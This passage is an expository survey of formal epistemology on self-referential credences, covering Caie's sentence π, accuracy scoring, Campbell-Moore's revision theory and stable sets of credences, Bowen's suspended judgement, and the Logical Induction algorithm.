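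The shopping analogy suits Emily's case better than it suits π. Your partner wants something before you go shopping, and there is a child in front of Emily whatever she believes. But whether π is true always depends on the agent's credence in it, so she can't first find out whether it is true and then fit her credence to the answer. Caie can also agree that a credence is good only if it fits the world, and add that we should check the fit in the world where somebody has that credence. This doesn't require him to claim that credences are good because of what they cause.

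For the same reason, Caie could accept much of what Wedgwood says in *Epistemic Teleology* in reply to him, Greaves and Carr. Wedgwood argues that we should assess a belief by the value it has itself, not by the value it promotes. The credences 1/2 and 1 have the accuracy that Caie attributes to them once somebody holds them.

In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) argue that philosophers have confused two projects, and that a widely accepted norm, Propriety, can't be true in epistemic decision theory as they think we should understand it. Carr found a similar problem with the usual demand that scoring rules be proper. If we count the effects of adopting a credence, somebody with credence 1/2 in the handstand expects to do better by adopting credence 0 or 1, whatever the scoring rule.

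If no measure of accuracy is proper once we count the effects of adopting credences, the standard argument for coherence is weaker, because it relies on proper scoring rules. Caie also can't reject the average absolute gap for being improper, so he needs another reason to prefer the Brier score.

### Three ways to score the same credences

In her thesis, Campbell-Moore compared the options for an agent who currently has credence 1/3 in π and 2/3 in ¬π. Since 1/3 is below 1/2, π is true. The table gives the Brier scores of three pairs of credences under each method, with the best score in each column in bold.

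| Credences in π and ¬π | Score if she adopted them | Expected score, using her present credences as weights | Score in the world her present credences make actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1 | **0.125** | 0.292 | 0.625 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.444 | **0.222** | 0.444 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.667 | **0** |

Caie's criterion evaluates the act of adopting credences, and it favors credences of 1/2 and 1. Ordinary expected accuracy, which is Carr's nonconsequentialist measure, favors the agent's current credences. With a strictly proper scoring rule, this is true of any coherent agent, so the measure adds nothing to the requirement of coherence.

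Campbell-Moore prefers to score every pair of credences at the world that the agent's present credences make actual. In that world π is true, so the best credences are 1 in π and 0 in its negation. She follows Konek and Levinstein, and takes the odd consequences of Caie's criterion as further support for their view.

Campbell-Moore explains her objection to ordinary expected accuracy with the example of Sophie, who is certain that a coin has landed tails. Sophie is also certain that her credences in heads and in tails are both 1. She is right about her credence in tails, but her credence in heads is actually 0. Her credences are still coherent, because no law of probability links her credence in heads to her credence in a sentence about that credence. She expects her credences to be perfectly accurate, so ordinary expected accuracy gives her no reason to change them.

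Campbell-Moore had meant to assume that Sophie knew what her own credences were, but the assumption made no difference to the calculation. The ordinary measure of accuracy treats "Sophie's credence" no differently from somebody else's credence or an objective chance. If we use her actual credences to settle which sentences about them are true, her mistake about them lowers her accuracy.

Carr noticed that the nonconsequentialist calculation permits mistakes like Sophie's, but she was more reluctant to forbid them all. What credences a person has is an empirical question, and a rational person could have misleading evidence about her own. So Sophie's case is a good reason to use an agent's self-knowledge when she has it, but not to require everybody to have it.

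Applying Campbell-Moore's method to π raises a further difficulty. The method assumes that the agent knows her credence in π is 1/3, from which she can work out that π is true. If she is certain of this and still has credence 1/3 in π, she is already incoherent. The method therefore relies on information that her credence in π doesn't reflect, much as Konek and Levinstein rely on the chances to correct Emily.

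This method always yields coherent credences, because truth values obey the probability axioms, so it doesn't support Caie's incoherent pair. But if the agent moved to credence 1 in π and 0 in its negation, she would make π false, and no exact credence in π is stable under this method.

Campbell-Moore proposes a more general version for agents who are also unsure about other things. We list the situations an agent might be in and give each a weight. In each situation, we use the credences she has there to determine what is true. We then average the inaccuracy of the candidate credences across the situations. The best credence in a sentence is the total weight of the situations where it is true.

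### Betting at a different number

Campbell-Moore gives matching advice about bets. An agent who knows that her credence in π is 1/3 also knows that π is true, so she should pay anything up to £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if π is true. If her credence were 0.6, π would be false and she should pay nothing. Betting this way avoids the guaranteed losses of betting at her credence, because the payoff depends on her credence and not on the price she offers.

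An agent should bet at her credences as usual on sentences that have nothing to do with those credences. Campbell-Moore tentatively suggests a rule for the mixed sentence "the coin landed heads or π". If the agent's credence in π is below 1/2, π is true, so the mixed sentence is certainly true and a £1 ticket on it is worth £1. Otherwise π is false, and the ticket is worth £1 times her credence in heads. Campbell-Moore leaves a general rule for future work.

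This advice does not help anyone who defines credences by betting behaviour. On that view, to have credence 1/3 in π is to be willing to pay up to about 33p for the ticket. An agent who changed her price would also change her credence, and every credence in π exposes her to a guaranteed loss.

Campbell-Moore avoids this by holding that there is more to credences than betting. Alice's story makes that easier to accept, since her boss responds to how confident she seems, not to the bets she would make. But Campbell-Moore's position has the strange result that if Alice knows her credence in the promotion is 1/3, she should be willing to stake everything she owns on getting it.

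## Later answers to sentences on which no exact credence is stable

An agent who measures accuracy as Campbell-Moore recommends can never settle on an exact credence in π. From 1/3 she should move to 1, which makes π false. She should then move to 0, which makes π true again. Whatever exact credence she starts with, she ends up in the same cycle:

1/3 → 1 → 0 → 1 → 0 → …

Her credences can be coherent at every step, and each change improves them by her own standard, but she knows in advance that she will want to undo it.

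### Revising without end

In her thesis, Campbell-Moore describes this cycle with a revision theory of probability. Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger had independently developed revision theories of truth to deal with the liar, a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. If we start by classing the liar as not true, it meets its condition for being true, so we class it as true at the next stage. It then fails that condition, so we class it as not true at the stage after. A revision theory studies the whole sequence of stages rather than picking one as correct. Ordinary sentences such as 0 = 0 soon settle on one classification, but the liar never does.

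At each stage, an agent's new credence in a sentence is the total weight of the situations where the sentence is true, given her old credences. Campbell-Moore's method of scoring accuracy recommends this new credence when used with the usual strictly proper measures, so an agent who kept trying to become more accurate would go through this sequence of credences.

Revising forever doesn't give her a stable credence either. A limit stage follows all the finite stages, and it needs its own rule. The rule Gupta and Nuel Belnap used carries over only settled verdicts, such as a sentence's being true from some stage onwards. Campbell-Moore's rule, which she published in 2019 according to an abstract on PhilPeople, carries over many other settled properties, as long as they survive taking limits. "At most 1/2" survives, but "below 1/2" does not, because a sequence of numbers below 1/2 can have 1/2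 as its limit. For π, the credence is always 0 or 1 after the first revision. This property survives, so the credence at the limit stage must also be 0 or 1, though the rule leaves open which, and the cycle starts again.

Campbell-Moore also extended a version by her supervisor, Hannes Leitgeb, in which a sentence's probability at each finite stage is the proportion of earlier stages at which it was true. If π starts with probability 0, its later probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. At the limit stage the probability is exactly 1/2, which makes π false, so the next probability is 0. Campbell-Moore thought it would be hard to use these proportions to model somebody's beliefs.

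The revision theory keeps classical logic and the probability axioms but gives up Caie's assumption that the agent can rationally settle on some exact credences.

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, considers the suggestion that a person who endlessly revises her credence as the evidence changes is doing exactly what she should. Bowen finds this somewhat persuasive for real people. But an ideal agent who understands the sentence beforehand knows that any exact credence will be unstable, and it seems she should be able to adopt an attitude she can keep.

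### Stable sets of credences

A credence function assigns a credence to every sentence. Some philosophers represent a person's opinions by a set of these functions instead of a single one, and call such opinions imprecise. Their usual reasons are that people's confidence isn't numerically exact, that imprecise evidence may call for imprecise opinions, and that people sometimes can't compare how likely two things are. Campbell-Moore found a different reason, that a set can be stable when no single credence function is.

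To revise a set, we revise each member and collect the results. The set is stable if we get the same set back. The table shows what happens to the set that contains certainty in π and certainty in its negation.

| Credences in π and ¬π | Truth value of π given these credences | Credences after revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | false | 0 and 1 |
| 0 and 1 | true | 1 and 0 |

Revision turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the set {0, 1} stays the same. When nothing else is uncertain, no other set is stable for π. Revision always produces a credence of 0 or 1, and a set containing only one of these would become a set containing only the other.

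The agent's state is the whole set of credences. It is stable in the sense that each member is the most accurate response to some member, usually a different one. Campbell-Moore rules out the possibility that one member is the agent's real credence and we just can't tell which, because each member is inaccurate in the world it would make actual.

This avoids the clash between coherence and introspection by dropping Caie's assumption that the agent has an exact credence. Both members of the set are coherent, but neither is introspective by itself. The member that assigns credence 1 to π also assigns credence 1 to the claim that the credence in π is below 1/2. That claim is false of this member but true of the other one, which we revised to obtain it.

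In return, the agent gives up any view about whether π is more likely than its negation. She also has no definite price for a ticket on π, which is worth £1 according to one member and nothing according to the other. Both members still assign credence 1 to "π or not π".

Stable sets aren't always so extreme. In a case based on one of Caie's, a player gives weight 0.9 to a situation in which she will score a free throw exactly when her credence that she will score is below 1/2. She gives the remaining 0.1 to a situation in which she will score no matter what she thinks. If her credence is below 1/2, she scores in both situations, so revision takes it to 1. Otherwise she scores only in the second, and revision takes it to 0.1. The stable set contains 0.1 and 1.

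There can also be more than one stable set, and stability alone doesn't tell you which to have. In Campbell-Moore's handstand case, you succeed exactly when your credence in success is at least 1/2. Certainty of success, certainty of failure, and the set containing both are all stable.

Many people who use sets of credences require them to have no gaps, so a set containing 0 and 1 must also contain everything in between. One reason is that the prices at which someone will buy and sell bets reveal only the highest and lowest credences in her set. Campbell-Moore keeps the gap. If we fill it in for π, revision takes us straight back to 0 and 1, so the added credences are not the most accurate from the standpoint of any member.

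Sets are also harder to assess for accuracy. Campbell-Moore reports that no strictly proper measure gives each set a single number as its score. She suggests scoring the members separately and collecting the scores, but her argument from accuracy to stable sets is unfinished because, as she admits, it isn't clear what minimising a collection of numbers means.

Jack Spencer raised a more basic difficulty with Campbell-Moore. If the agent's state is the whole set, an introspective agent should be able to recognise this, and then the conflict with introspection returns. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when at least one member of the agent's set gives it a credence below 1/2. If some member does, the agent knows that the sentence is true, so every member should give it credence 1. If no member does, the agent knows that it is false, so every member should give it credence 0. Both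 cases lead to contradiction. Campbell-Moore's thesis avoids such sentences only because its formal language can't describe sets of credences, and she left the problem for future research.

In a 2018 talk at the London School of Economics, *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, Campbell-Moore recommended imprecise probabilities to anyone who finds that whatever belief they adopt makes them want to change their mind. In *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021), she started from theories on which it can be indeterminate whether a sentence is true. These theories can give a stable interpretation to a language that contains the liar sentence, and she used the same method to find epistemic states that don't undermine themselves. According to her University of Bristol staff profile, *Dr Catrin Campbell-Moore*, the Leverhulme Trust funded her project "Undermining Beliefs and Imprecise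 Probabilities" from September 2019 to August 2022. Her chapter "Epistemic Dilemmas, Undermining Scenarios and Determinate Recommendations" came out in 2026 in Nick Hughes's edited collection *Essays on Epistemic Dilemmas* (Oxford University Press).

In 2015, the same year as her reply to Caie, Campbell-Moore also published a version with intervals. It follows Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. The lower end of the interval for a sentence is the weight of the situations where it is true, and the upper end is the weight of those where it is not false. Since π is neither true nor false, its interval runs from 0 to 1. If the intervals are revised repeatedly, they eventually stop changing, and ordinary sentences still get a single number. An agent can be introspective in the sense that, if it is true that her credence is at least some number, she is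 certain that it is. This doesn't cause trouble with π, because the statement about her credence in π is neither true nor false. But this version gives up classical logic as well as exact credences, so the agent is no longer certain of "π or not π".

### Suspending judgement

Bowen also gives up exact credences, but she starts from the ordinary idea of suspending judgement. Her main example, which she calls the Probabilistic Liar, is a sentence α that works like π for an agent called Alex.

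She agrees with Caie that it is implausible for rationality to require an agent to have poor access to her own mind. But she finds it just as implausible that rationality would require an agent with exact credences to have a credence above 1/2 in a claim and at least 1/2 in its negation. She adds that, on some theories of credence, nobody could have the credences Caie recommends. She cites Campbell-Moore's 2015 objections as one way to resist Caie's accuracy argument, though her own proposal doesn't depend on them.

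Bowen models her answer on Tim Maudlin's treatment of the liar sentence as neither true nor false. A person can similarly suspend judgement about something instead of believing or disbelieving it. She argues that suspending judgement differs from having a credence of 1/2. The difference is clear in Alex's case, because a credence of 1/2 would make α false and leave Alex with the same problem as any other exact credence.

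Bowen represents suspended judgement by a set of credence functions. On one common interpretation, each member of the set is an acceptable way of making a person's opinion precise, and it is indeterminate which opinion that person has. Bowen prefers to treat the whole set as a determinate attitude. She thinks we can explain degrees of belief by comparisons, such as thinking that rain is at least as likely as snow. When the members of the set disagree about a comparison, the person definitely has no view on it. Bowen weakens probabilism less than Caie does, because she never recommends incoherent exact credences.

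Applying this to α raises a worry. If Alex suspends judgement and so has no exact credence in α, it seems that she doesn't have a credence below 0.5. Then α is false, and she can work this out. This problem arises unless it is indeterminate whether she has a credence below 0.5 when she suspends judgement. Such indeterminacy fits Bowen's view that the Probabilistic Liar is a case of indeterminacy, but it is harder to reconcile with her claim that suspended judgement is a determinate attitude.

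Bowen also discusses new sentences that depend on the agent's set of credences, like the one that caused trouble for Campbell-Moore's stable sets. These sentences create what philosophers call a revenge problem, in which solving a paradox provides the material for a new one. Suspending judgement doesn't work here, so Bowen proposes that the agent should have an indeterminate attitude, which she represents by a set of sets of credences. Somebody can then construct a further sentence about indeterminate attitudes, which Bowen answers with a further level of indeterminacy. The series has no end, but she can recommend an attitude at each level, whereas an agent who keeps revising exact credences never reaches such an attitude.

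If indeterminate attitudes are the answer to the later sentences, one might ask why they aren't also the answer to α. Bowen replies that indeterminacy covers different phenomena, and that there need not be one right attitude to all of them. She returned to the general question of how to respond to indeterminacy in a 2023 poster, *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*.

### Logical induction

We can also keep exact credences and give up perfect self-knowledge. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities. The algorithm revises these probabilities day by day as a slow deductive process supplies it with theorems.

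"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Its central requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited amount. This is a weaker version of the requirement to avoid Dutch books.

They construct a different sentence like π for each day. The sentence for day n is true exactly when the algorithm's probability for it on day n is below 1/2. They prove that this probability approaches 1/2 as n increases. The same holds for any other rational threshold between 0 and 1, so with a threshold of 80%, the probabilities approach 80%.

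Suppose a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, your probability for this very claim will be below 80%." If you become very confident that it will be, your probability is too high for the claim to be true, so you should lower it. If you become confident that it won't be, your probability is low enough to make the claim true, so you should raise it. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

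Traders keep the algorithm's probabilities near the threshold in the same way, by buying when the price is too low and selling when it is too high. With a threshold of 1/2, a trader who could buy at every price below 1/2 and sell at every other price would gain about 50 cents a day at the algorithm's expense. An agent who bets at her credence in π faces the same guaranteed loss. But Garrabrant and colleagues require the amount a trader buys or sells to vary continuously with the price, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 1/2.

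The algorithm is still largely introspective. If its probability for a sentence is above 1/2 by more than a small margin, it comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that this probability is above 1/2, and the margin shrinks to nothing over time. This is not guaranteed for a probability within the margin. So this approach drops Caie's assumption that an agent can know exactly which side of 1/2 her credence is on, as well as the assumption that she sees all the consequences of arithmetic at once.

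Caie's agent can be certain of ¬π because she knows that her credence in π is exactly 1/2, which makes π false. The algorithm can't determine whether its probability for such a sentence is above or below 1/2, so it can't be similarly certain of the negation. Its probabilities for the sentence and its negation both end up near 1/2, and their sum approaches 1. Its Brier score for the pair is therefore close to 1/4, the best that a coherent agent can achieve on π.

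These results hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues don't guarantee a sensible probability for any one sentence on any one day, and they describe the algorithm as impractical. Each of their sentences is also about a particular day, and once that day has passed, the algorithm can compute what its probability was and whether the sentence was true. An agent thinking about π can't wait, because π always depends on her current credence. If she also knows exactly what that credence is, as Caie supposed, she can't be uncertain which side of 1/2 it is on, and that uncertainty is what allows the algorithm's probabilities to stay close to 1/2.
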